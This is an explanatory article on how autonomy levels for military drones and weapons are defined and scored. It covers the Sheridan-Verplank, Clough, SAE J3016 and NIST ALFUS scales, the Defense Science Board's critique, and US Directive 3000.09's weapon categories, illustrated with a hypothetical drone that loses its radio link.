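# Autonomy levels for military unmanned systems, and why rare situations make decisions hard to automate

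## What an autonomy level describes

An unmanned system is a vehicle or munition with no person aboard, such as an aerial drone, a robot boat or a robot ground vehicle, together with the control station and links people use to run it. The limits of the category are partly a matter of convention. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary that the US standards agency NIST compiled with engineers from government and industry, includes stationary ground sensors and unattended munitions but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. That exclusion works less well now, because a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target to dive at, is part drone and part missile.

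An autonomy level is a rank or score for how much of a stated task a system does without a human, under stated conditions. Armed forces and their suppliers use these levels to sort unmanned systems. Several formal scales exist, but a level on any of them means little unless the task and conditions are also given. Much of the confusion about military autonomy comes from leaving out one of the two.

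### The functions of an engagement

In a hypothetical but ordinary mission, an operator sends a drone to find armoured vehicles inside a bounded area, such as a stretch of farmland ten kilometres by five behind enemy lines. The drone carries a camera, a warhead and software that recognises vehicles. It sends video back by radio, and the operator has to approve any attack. Halfway through the flight the radio link fails, perhaps because the enemy is jamming it or a hill is blocking the signal. The drone must now go on or turn back without instructions from the operator.

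Weapons that find and attack targets by themselves are expected to allow operations where communications are poor or absent, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Some firms already sell a partial solution. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, one form of which takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones advertises a module of this kind and claims that it stays on target through jamming, even when the target is moving.

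The attack itself breaks down into seven functions, and the failure of the link affects them unequally.

| Function | What it involves | Who does it while the link holds | Who does it if the drone goes on alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Reach the area and stay inside it | Drone | Drone |
| Detect | Notice that an object is there | Drone, with the operator watching the video | Drone |
| Track | Keep hold of the object's position and motion | Drone | Drone |
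| Identify | Settle what the object is | Drone proposes, operator confirms | Drone |
| Decide | Attack this object, now, with this weapon, or hold back | Operator | Drone, by rules that people wrote before launch |
| Strike | Bring the weapon onto the object | Drone | Drone |
| Assess | Find out what the attack did | Operator, through a second drone | Nobody, until another drone arrives |

Detection and identification make up most of what engineers call perception, the turning of sensor data into statements about what is present and where. Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last stretch of flight towards an object that somebody has already chosen. The functions a drone needs to continue without its link depend on when the link fails. If the operator has picked a vehicle and the drone is already diving, it needs only tracking and terminal guidance. If the drone is still searching,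 it must also identify a target and decide to attack it.

Other sources divide the functions differently. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) has separate sections on autonomy for mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and the system's monitoring of its own health. For combat aircraft that fly as "wingmen" to crewed ones, Wood and colleagues list tasks ranging from navigation and fuel use to target selection and damage assessment. Both lists are valid, but the seven functions have the advantage of separating finding a target from choosing to attack it, which everyday military language tends to combine. Even careful definitions can combine them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has held expert meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014, defines them as weapons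 that can "select" and attack targets without human intervention, and it uses "select" to cover searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as well as selection itself.

### Automation and autonomy

Engineers usually describe a machine that acts on its own as a closed loop: it receives information through sensors, processes it with control software, and acts without a human stepping in. The ICRC, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), describes three terms used for such machines. An "automatic" machine carries out fixed actions whatever happens around it, like a factory robot repeating one weld. An "automated" machine adjusts to feedback from its surroundings. An "autonomous" machine also does some of its own analysis of its situation.

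The same report, however, says that there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, and that some systems once considered autonomous are now considered merely automated because the technology has advanced. The ICRC therefore uses one word for both. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from an AI newsletter, gives the everyday example of cruise control, which holds a steady speed and leaves the rest of the driving to the driver.

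*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), written at the US research organisation CNA, uses a stricter definition. It reserves "autonomous" for systems that compose and choose among courses of action from their own understanding of the world, and that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. Few weapons would meet this definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses a much broader one. It counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a mine goes off in response to whatever steps on it and no human chooses the victim.

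Part of the dispute is about law, because a narrow definition keeps weapons already in service outside any new rules. In a 2016 paper for the UN talks on such weapons, the ICRC noted that some narrow definitions separate "highly automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones, but replied that many experts see no clear technical difference. The terms remain unsettled. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat autonomy as a spectrum and find no accepted standard or benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

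For most practical purposes, one can avoid this dispute by asking whether a human or the machine performs each function. That question doesn't capture everything Ilachinski's criterion does, because two drones may both fly, search and strike without help but behave completely differently in situations their designers never thought of.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system needs that person's approval for each action. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it, but it otherwise proceeds without approval. A human out of the loop cannot watch or stop it in time. US policy bases its weapon categories on the same distinctions.

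According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a supervisor on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a permanent radio link or a physical switch. A supervisor who lacks any of these is out of the loop, even if the manual describes the role as on the loop. The report gives the example of air defence systems that have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. The operator was at the console and had a way to stop the weapon, but not enough time to use it.

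So the human's position can change during a flight without any change to the software. The operator of the example drone starts in the loop. If the link fails and the drone turns back, there is no attack decision to classify. If it instead keeps searching and attacks what it finds, the operator is out of the loop for that decision, although a person still chose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch.

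### High in one function, absent in another

A system's functions can be automated to different degrees. Large armed drones can fly and navigate by themselves while a human, often very far away, controls the targeting. A ship's close-in gun system is close to the reverse. It plays no part in navigation, but in its autonomous mode it can pick out an incoming missile and fire on it. The landmine is the extreme case because it cannot move but strikes with complete autonomy.

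Other weapons fall between these, with control passing between human and machine at a particular step. A UN panel of experts claimed that the Turkish Kargu drone had operated in an autonomous mode, but it had no corroborating evidence. The manufacturer then specified that the drone identifies and tracks targets by computer vision and needs a human operator to engage them. This account comes from CEPA, a Washington think tank, and relies on statements from the company and one of its engineers. The Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, automates a slightly later part of the attack. According to Transformer, once a human has selected the target, the drone can do the rest by itself, including the final strike.

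SIPRI's survey, as the ICRC reports it, found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to a human. A single score for the whole machine would hide this difference. The ICRC's 2026 paper distinguishes between these functions, noting that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a target that a human has defined beforehand, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

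### Operating conditions

A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, targets, communication links and opposition for which engineers design it and authorities approve it. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, mostly work, but only in a limited number of carefully mapped places.

NIST's definitions include this dependence. NIST defines a system as "fully autonomous" only "within a defined scope", and it rates capability by the difficulty of the mission and of the environment as well as by independence from humans. Ilachinski argues that a scale from 0 for complete human control to 10 for full autonomy has limited practical use because it ignores the context.

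Context matters partly for technical reasons. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises the SIPRI survey, the feasibility of automating a task depends on whether developers can state it as a mathematical problem and map or model the environment in advance. Both are easier on open sea with one missile approaching than in a town. SIPRI also found that the performance of automatic targeting drops rapidly as the surroundings become more cluttered and the weather worsens. If the example drone earned its rating over open fields in clear weather, the rating does not show how well it will perform over a village in fog.

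Armed forces already make autonomy tolerable by limiting the conditions in which it is used. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor. Much of their good record may therefore be due to these conditions, which is a reason to be careful about expecting the same record from a drone that roams.

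An autonomy level doesn't describe how reliable or predictable a system is. The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a system does what its makers intended, and predictability as knowledge of what will happen in a particular use. A system can be reliable without being predictable. In the ICRC's example, a loitering weapon that homes on radar signals might detect and attack the right type of radar every time, but the person who launched it would still not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby.

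If the example drone loses its link, its operator can no longer supervise it, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do. NIST lists several acceptable reactions when a system cannot carry out its original mission: replan on board, hover or stop until an instruction arrives, or continue in a degraded state if the mission requires it. None of these is safe in every case; a drone that hovers while its link is jammed, for example, may never receive an instruction.

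### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a rare situation that the designers, the training data or the tests covered badly or not at all. For example, a car with driver assistance that brakes for red traffic lights might also brake behind a lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site. The sensors work and nobody is driving badly, but no one anticipated the situation.

The long tail is the large set of very rare situations, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Each hardly matters by itself, but together they make up a share of operations too big to ignore. Ilachinski points out that a complex environment has too many possible states for anyone to specify or test them all, so engineers cannot work through these situations one by one.

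The friendly-fire accidents are a plausible military example. Air defence crews expect hostile missiles and aircraft, and a friendly aircraft that the system treats as a threat ought to be a rare exception. The ICRC cites those accidents to show how little time operators have, so they are evidence that such cases occur, but not of how often. For the example drone, the edge case might be a tank that its own side captured that morning, or a crew climbing out with their hands up. In both cases, the software could correctly identify a tank at that spot, and the attack would still be wrong.

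Cases like these lie behind a common claim about military autonomy that detection and tracking improve with more data and repeated measurement, while the decision to attack stays hard to automate because the situations that matter most are too rare to learn from or to test. How far this is true, if at all, is contested. SIPRI's finding about clutter and bad weather suggests that perception is not solved either. The decision to fire, meanwhile, has been automated for years in ships' guns and in the systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles, though under human supervision and in narrow conditions. The real divide may be between common and rare situations, and decisions may look harder to automate than perception mainly because more of their rare situations depend on facts that no camera records.

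## Scales of autonomy and how a level is assigned

Engineers had been ranking machines by their independence for about twenty-five years before US military programmes tried to agree on a common scale. The scales all use numbered levels, usually with manual or remote control at the bottom, but they rank different things. Some rank how a person and a computer share one decision, while others rank what an aircraft can do or who is driving a car, so "Level 5" means little unless its scale is named.

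### Ten ways to share a decision

The best-known list comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An operator on a ship often can't steer an underwater robot moment by moment, because signals travel badly through seawater, so the robot's computer has to make some of the decisions. Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. The wording most engineers now use dates from 2000 and runs roughly as follows.

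| Level | The computer's part in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
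| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

One assigns a level without calculation, by picking a single decision and working out who proposes the options, who chooses, whose consent is necessary and who is told afterwards. For weapons, the important step is from level 5 to level 6, because the operator's silence then allows an attack instead of preventing it. If the operator's radio fails at level 5, the weapon does not fire, whereas at level 6 it fires when the veto period runs out. This is also roughly where the human moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

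At the top four of the ten levels, 7 to 10, the human is out of the loop and can't prevent the action. These levels differ mainly in what the human learns afterwards. The scale doesn't measure the quality of decisions, so a computer at level 10 may choose its targets well or fire at everything that moves.

### A level for each stage

Sheridan returned to the list with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, but computers also take over work that comes before a choice. The paper therefore splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gives each stage its own level of automation.

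The result is a profile with a level for each stage. While its link holds, the example drone would rate high on acquiring information because it searches the area by itself, on analysis because its software recognises vehicles, and on action because it steers itself into the target. It would rate in the middle of the scale only on deciding, because the operator has to approve the attack.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also offered a method for choosing levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it will affect people's workload, their understanding of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and their skills, which fade without practice. The designer then weighs how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. For these reasons, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to accept high levels of automation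 for handling information than for making decisions with serious consequences.

Their argument is largely that an operator who has stopped making a decision is badly placed to take it back when the computer gets it wrong. This reason for caution is separate from the rarity of difficult situations, and would apply even to a computer that was trained on plenty of data but still sometimes failed.

### Ranking the aircraft

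Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory ranked the abilities of the unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) itself on a scale from 0 to 10 in *Metrics, Schmetrics! How The Heck Do You Determine A UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* (2002). An evaluator compares the aircraft with a written description at each level under the headings observe, orient, decide and act, which come from US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making.

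At level 0 a person flies the aircraft remotely, and at level 1 it executes a mission that people planned in advance. A level 2 aircraft can change to another stored or uploaded plan. At levels 3 and 4 the aircraft responds increasingly well to faults and unexpected events, for example by working out a new flight path on board. Aircraft coordinate with each other in real time at level 5 and cooperate in real time at level 6. From level 7 to level 9 they know more and more about the battle around them, up to a swarm that understands it collectively, and at level 10 they are fully autonomous.

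Moving up Clough's scale therefore depends mostly on teamwork. On a plain reading, a lone drone that picked its targets flawlessly would get no further than level 4, because it has no other aircraft to coordinate with. The ranking includes little about the human's role. A landmine operates without human approval, so it belongs at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, but a flying equivalent would rank near the bottom of Clough's.

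### Cars, where the level includes the conditions

SAE International, the engineering society that writes many of the car industry's standards, publishes J3016, a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5. The levels apply to individual features, such as a motorway pilot, so one car can have features at several levels.

Levels are assigned by elimination. A feature that continuously controls either steering or speed is at level 1, and one that controls both is at level 2, provided the human still watches the road. If the system also watches the road, the level depends on who must respond when something goes wrong. At level 3 a human must take over on request, while at level 4 the system can bring the car to a reasonably safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. Features at levels 1 to 4 are classified only for their specified operating conditions, whereas a level 5 feature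 must work wherever an ordinary driver could drive.

A level 4 rating is incomplete without its operating conditions. A shuttle that follows one fixed route at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city can both be level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. Nobody has to measure how well the feature works, so a system that performs poorly can still be level 4.

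Military scales could adopt the explicit conditions fairly easily, but the fallback is harder to adopt because a drone that loses its link over enemy territory can't pull over as a car can.

### ALFUS and its three axes

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework was the most ambitious attempt to combine independence, ability and conditions. NIST's working group, which included Clough, held seventeen workshops between July 2003 and August 2007 and published its models that December.

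The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" but later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability", because it decided that independence from humans was not enough to rate a system by. Its example was a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which few people would call highly autonomous. The group therefore scored a system on mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. It used the term "autonomy level" only for human independence and treated the other two as context.

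NIST's volume includes reference descriptions, shortened here, for some of the levels on each axis's scale of 0 to 10. Military programmes could fill in the levels between them.

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Teams of teams; all planning in real time | Least margin for error; most change and uncertainty | Works alone, with almost no human interaction |
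| 7 | Team missions; much planning in real time | Highly dynamic, complex and hostile | Human sets strategic goals and interacts 6–35% of the time |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle; limited planning in real time | Changing but simple | Human approves decisions, sets tactical goals and interacts 36–65% of the time |
| 1 | Basic skills and tasks for subsystems | Static and simple | Human decides, gives waypoints and interacts 66–95% of the time |
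| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

Evaluators use several metrics for each axis. For mission complexity, they consider how many layers of subtasks the mission contains, how many vehicles and functions it involves, how much knowledge it requires, and how many decisions depend on one another. Rules of engagement, the military orders on when force is permissible, are part of this decision structure. Evaluators also rate the system's situational awareness, collaboration, and the share of the mission that the system can perform without a prior plan.

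The group measures human independence by the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, the share of the plan that people made beforehand, and the operator's workload. It also rates the kind of orders the human gives, from assigning a whole mission down to moving individual motors. Its ratings for communication range from systems that rely on humans to decide what to communicate to systems that find the right person and negotiate. The group considered adding a metric called "robotic independence", based on the levels of Sheridan and his colleagues, but in 2007 this candidate still needed more work.

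Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, jamming, enemy fire and decoys, along with how fast they change and how well the system can tell them apart. The group also proposed a general measure, the solution ratio:

environmental complexity = choices the system could make ÷ choices that meet the mission's objectives

On miles of flat, open ground every move is acceptable, so the ratio of possible to acceptable moves is 1. If only three of twelve possible headings avoid the obstacles, the ratio is 4. If no correct choice exists, the complexity is infinite. The group recognised that a wide bridge and a narrow one can have the same ratio, so it proposed separate grades of difficulty. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle, for example, counts as highly restrictive.

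This works reasonably well for driving, where anyone can see whether the vehicle went off the road. It is much less useful for an engagement decision. The example drone can attack or hold back, and if one of these is right, the ratio is 2. The ratio is the same for an enemy tank alone in a field and a tank that friendly troops captured that morning, even though the correct choices are opposite and the second is far easier to get wrong. Someone also has to know which choice is correct before calculating the ratio.

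### How the scores combine

An evaluator first picks the relevant metrics and gives them weights, then breaks the mission into tasks, subtasks and basic skills. The evaluator scores the lowest-level items, averages those scores to get scores for the tasks above, and continues upwards until the mission has a score on each axis. For a system that is still a concept, the evaluator can score the first layer of tasks directly.

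NIST's worked example is a mission to reconnoitre a route. One of its subtasks is to move to a standoff position, a point at a distance from the objective. In the calculation for mission complexity, this subtask scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of metrics, whereas a normal weighted average divides by the sum of the weights. Dividing by that sum, 2.2, gives about 7.1. With the working group's formula, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would receive 11 on a ten-point scale. Elsewhere in the same volume, the group recommended using only weights of 0 and 1 until it had better guidance, which would give exactly 7. The same two ratings can therefore produce 7, 7.1 or 7.8, depending on the weights and the divisor.

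Averaging can also hide a weakness. The group pointed out that a vehicle with poor perception can't support complex tactical behaviour, so the lower of the two scores is then more informative than the average. A vehicle that scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactics would average 5 but perform more like a 2.

One proposal combined the axes into a single number. Each axis is scored from 0 to 3, and the level is the sum of the scores, with level 10 reserved as an ultimate goal. A remotely controlled machine that scores 3 for mission complexity, 3 for environment and 0 for independence therefore reaches level 6, the same as a machine that scores 2 on every axis. The group presented the method as a hypothesis and generally considered a single index an oversimplification.

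### What the working group left unsettled

The group acknowledged that much remained unresolved. The axes overlap because a mission always takes place in some environment, and members disagreed about whether a mission becomes less complex when a human does part of it. Many metrics had no agreed scale. The group wondered whether to measure workload by mouse clicks, the number of screens, or how long an operator could safely look away. It also considered adding a fourth axis for equipment, because a better camera or a faster processor makes a system more capable without changing its mission.

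The workshops also discussed a more basic problem, whether levels can be compared across machines. One question was whether an ant has the same autonomy level as an unmanned vehicle if both are fully independent. The two have the same level of independence from humans and differ only on the other axes. The group leaned towards comparing systems within a category, such as aircraft or urban missions, but had no guidelines for defining the categories.

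The framework also lets each programme write its own list of levels, so two programmes could both follow ALFUS correctly and still mean different things by "level 5". The group gave two acceptable examples, in which human and machine share the work equally at the fifth of eight levels and at the sixth of eleven. The contractors for Future Combat Systems, a US Army modernisation programme, used five levels, from remote control to autonomous.

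Finally, the group had not settled how a fixed level relates to one that changes during a mission. It usually used levels nominally, to describe a task or a system, while accepting that the values may vary from moment to moment. This is a serious gap for a drone that may lose its link halfway through a flight.

### Scoring the example drone

The table gives the example drone's approximate ranks before and after the link fails, assuming that the drone then carries on and attacks what it finds.

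| Scale | Link holds | Link fails and the drone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for the decision to attack | 5 | 10 |
| Clough | 2 | 2 |
| ALFUS, human independence | 4 | Anywhere from 4 to 10 |
| ALFUS, mission complexity | 4 | 4 |
| ALFUS, environmental complexity | 4 | 7 if the enemy is jamming, otherwise 4 |

When its radio fails, the drone moves from the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's list to the top. It needed approval before, but now it attacks without asking or reporting, since it has no link and its warhead destroys it. On Clough's scale it stays at about level 2, because it flies a stored plan and can change to another, and losing contact with its operator gives it no new abilities.

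ALFUS can place the same drone at several levels, even on one axis. Suppose the link holds for an hour-long flight, and the operator watches the video for fifty minutes but gives commands for only three. If watching counts as interaction, the human is active 83% of the time and the drone belongs near level 1. If only commands count, the figure is 5%, which puts the drone close to level 10. By the written descriptions of the levels, it is at level 4, because a human approves decisions and sets tactical goals. NIST's group suggested splitting interaction time into acting, monitoring and collecting data, but left this for later. If the link fails, the time metric points to level 10 for the rest of the flight, but people still chose the area, the targets and the plan, which suggests a lower level.

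The ranks differ because the scales measure different things, which would be tolerable if people always named the scale. It is more troubling that none of the numbers in the table change when the captured tank appears in the search area with its new crew inside. They also wouldn't change if the designers replaced the software with a version that held fire whenever a vehicle was behaving oddly. The two versions would have the same levels but might behave in opposite ways in the situation where their behavior mattered most.

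ALFUS comes closest to capturing the difference, since its metrics include uncertainty, decoys and rules of engagement. But these metrics mostly grade how hard a mission or environment is in general, and averaging the scores dilutes any difference they do capture. If nine subtasks score 8 and the tenth, recognising that an attack would be wrong, scores 0, the equally weighted average is still 7.2.

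### The advice to abandon levels

Five years after the ALFUS volume, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, told the Department of Defense to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy" (*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, 2012). The task force thought that the armed forces were underusing proven functions, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a loss of communications, and that levels were part of the reason.

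Some of the task force's reasons concern the concept of levels itself, which implies that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that designers can build a vehicle to operate at one step for a whole mission. But a system performs many functions at the same time, some with a human in the loop and some without, so it can be at several levels at once. The task force thought that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how human and machine were interacting at a given moment, and that many planners had misread it as a series of levels for whole vehicles to advance through.

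Other reasons concern how levels affect programmes. Planners who treat levels as a roadmap concentrate on adding functions to the machine and neglect how it works with its operator. According to the Defense Science Board, this leads to brittle designs, which perform well in expected situations but badly in others, and the forces then need extra people to fill the gaps. The services had also spent considerable time and money reconciling competing definitions. The task force suspected that talk of levels also fed fears of uncontrolled machines, although in its view no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

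The conceptual criticism is hard to dispute. The example drone was at level 5 and at level 10 on the same scale during a single flight, and NIST's group had conceded in 2007 that levels might vary during a mission. The claim that levels cause brittle designs is plausible but less certain. The panel that made it had reviewed many studies and seen the services' plans, but it also blamed poor design, rushed deployment and inadequate training for the troubles of unmanned systems, so it is difficult to say how much of the brittleness the levels caused.

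The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine every system from three points of view instead of assigning it a level. Two of these are the chain of command and the course of the mission. The chain of command runs from the person who controls the vehicle and its sensors, through the team leader who plans and coordinates, to the mission commander who assesses the wider situation. Designers should say which mental tasks the human does and which the computer does at each position. They should also consider the course of the mission, because the right division of labour may change between launch, search, attack and return, or when the weather worsens or a new target appears. The board's task force observed that most work on autonomy had gone into the parts of a mission that run to plan.

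The remaining view is of the compromises in a design. The task force listed five, each with a benefit and a typical unintended consequence.

| Compromise | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Best result against resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | More brittleness |
| Efficient against thorough planning | Balanced use of computing power | Commitment to a wrong plan that is hard to revise |
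| Central against distributed control | Actions suited to the right level of command | High cost of coordination |
| Local against global view | Balance between area and detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, and risk management that fits the priorities | Breakdown of collaboration |

This framework does not produce a number, and a designer could complete it badly, but it prompts a discussion that the scales leave out. The makers of the example drone could train its software intensively on enemy tanks in open fields and get excellent results there. To complete the first row of the table, they would have to consider what they had given up, such as the ability to cope with a familiar tank in an unfamiliar situation. The framework does not supply the edge cases, so they would still have to think of the captured tank themselves.

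### Levels as shorthand

Levels remain in use despite the board's advice because they meet a practical need. According to NIST's group, the people who write military requirements had struggled for years to find a common way to express them. They wanted simple terms for explaining autonomy to decision-makers and a detailed tool for working with developers and testers. The board's three views may help a design team, but they are of little use to an official who must state in one line of a contract how independent a vehicle should be. J3016 is an encouraging precedent. Each of its levels specifies how the driver and the system divide the work, which is why carmakers, regulators and journalists can use its numbers widely, though often carelessly.

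The board's objections apply when a level is used to label a whole machine or a milestone in its development. They have less force when a level is assigned to one function at one moment, which is how the task force itself understood Sheridan's list. For example, "Level 5 for the decision to attack, while the link holds" is clear, and a reader can tell from it what will happen if the operator never answers.

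A draft from November 2026 would give such statements a formal place. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that no single definition of these weapons can suit every purpose. They start from a deliberately broad definition that covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and attack targets without human input at the time. Broad definitions already include landmines, and Lundgren and Wood say that, read literally, they could even include a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda.

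Lundgren and Wood therefore treat the base as a template with optional slots. One slot is "with autonomy of level n", and another lists the functions the autonomy applies to. Other slots can specify, for instance, whether the weapon is for use against people or objects, and whether its designers meant it to be lethal. They include the functions because the same degree of autonomy can be harmless in one function and alarming in another. In their example, a machine that tracks a target that a human has already identified raises far fewer concerns than one that finds the target itself and hands the tracking to a human.

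They also want a refined definition to state whether a system can alter its own programming after deployment, but they deliberately leave this ability out of the base definition. Weapons that learn in the field would probably be impossible to test adequately, and so probably illegal. Requiring such learning in the base definition would therefore prejudge the debate against all autonomous weapons.

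The proposal meets several of the board's objections, since it attaches the level to functions and doesn't require one value for the whole machine. But Lundgren and Wood regard autonomy as a sliding scale and do not choose a scale of levels, so whoever uses the template has to explain what n means. Two governments could agree to restrict weapons above level 5 and later discover that one meant Clough's scale and the other meant Sheridan and Verplank's. The first government would have agreed to limit aircraft that cooperate closely with each other, while the second would have agreed to limit weapons that fire without approval.

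The template might describe the example drone as a weapon against objects that has level 5 autonomy, on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in deciding to attack. That would be true only until the link failed, so the drafter would have to add level 10 for the rest of the flight or require the drone to turn back. None of the ten kinds of refinement that Lundgren and Wood discuss covers operating conditions, but they leave the list open. A drafter could borrow the idea from J3016 and add "over open farmland, in clear weather", though the captured tank could still appear under those conditions.

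## How military doctrine classifies autonomous weapons

Armed forces generally don't use numbered levels in their rules for autonomous weapons. US policy classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, and this largely determines who has to approve a weapon before the forces can use it. The Red Cross applies nearly the same test. Britain, NATO and China have at times used definitions with further conditions, such as an ability to understand orders or to learn, so a weapon that is autonomous under US policy can fail to qualify under those definitions.

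### The American categories

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original from November 2012. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype that lets the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

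In a semi-autonomous weapon, almost everything except target selection can be automatic. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator. Once the operator has selected targets, it may rank them, determine when to fire, and guide itself to them. Part of the engagement decision, its timing, can therefore be automated too.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with a human in the loop and treats "operator-supervised" as closest to a human on the loop. The match fails for a "fire and forget" missile, which is semi-autonomous because a person selects the target, even though it may be impossible to call back after launch.

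The directive also counts missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired such a missile at an hour-old position in a busy shipping lane, it might home in on a different ship. The reason for calling it semi-autonomous would then no longer apply, even though the missile itself was the same.

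A "specific target group" must be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks or one flotilla, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a drone after "the column at the crossroads" has selected a target group. If the order is "armoured vehicles in this area", the drone makes the selection, because the operator has only described a type of target.

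Just Security describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they attacked something unlawfully.

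Some weapons also fit both main definitions, because a weapon is classed as autonomous by what it can do but as semi-autonomous by what people intend it to do. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 drones from the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. It also reports that Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. However, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Forces using the drones apparently operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

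A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the special review if no one intends it to operate as an autonomous weapon in any of its modes. Because the exemption depends on intent, new orders could move a weapon from one category to the other without any engineering work. To prevent this, the directive requires commanders to get specific approval before they use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions.

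The directive excludes some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber weapons. It also excludes unarmed vehicles. If mines were not excluded, landmines would probably count as autonomous weapons. The directive covers weapons that apply both lethal and non-lethal force.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless one of four exemptions applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

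| Exempt weapons | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which anyone intends the weapon to function autonomously |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard | An operator can intervene; the targets are equipment; the attack leaves little time or comes in large numbers |
| Supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels | An operator can intervene; the targets are equipment |
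| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | The targets are equipment |

A ship's close-in gun fits the second row when it fires at incoming missiles. The exemption depends on the gun's purpose, targets and supervision, which limit its use much as operating conditions limit the use of a self-driving car. The gun also faces relatively few kinds of situation, because it fires only at fast objects approaching the ship. This makes the lighter procedure easier to defend, although the directive does not give it as the reason for the exemption. None of the three exemptions for autonomous weapons covers weapons that select people as targets.

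Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and legal reviews, and officials have to document why the exemption applies. For other weapons, the senior officials first examine the design and the plans for its use to check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator before continuing. They also check how the design and plans account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether there is a preliminary legal review.

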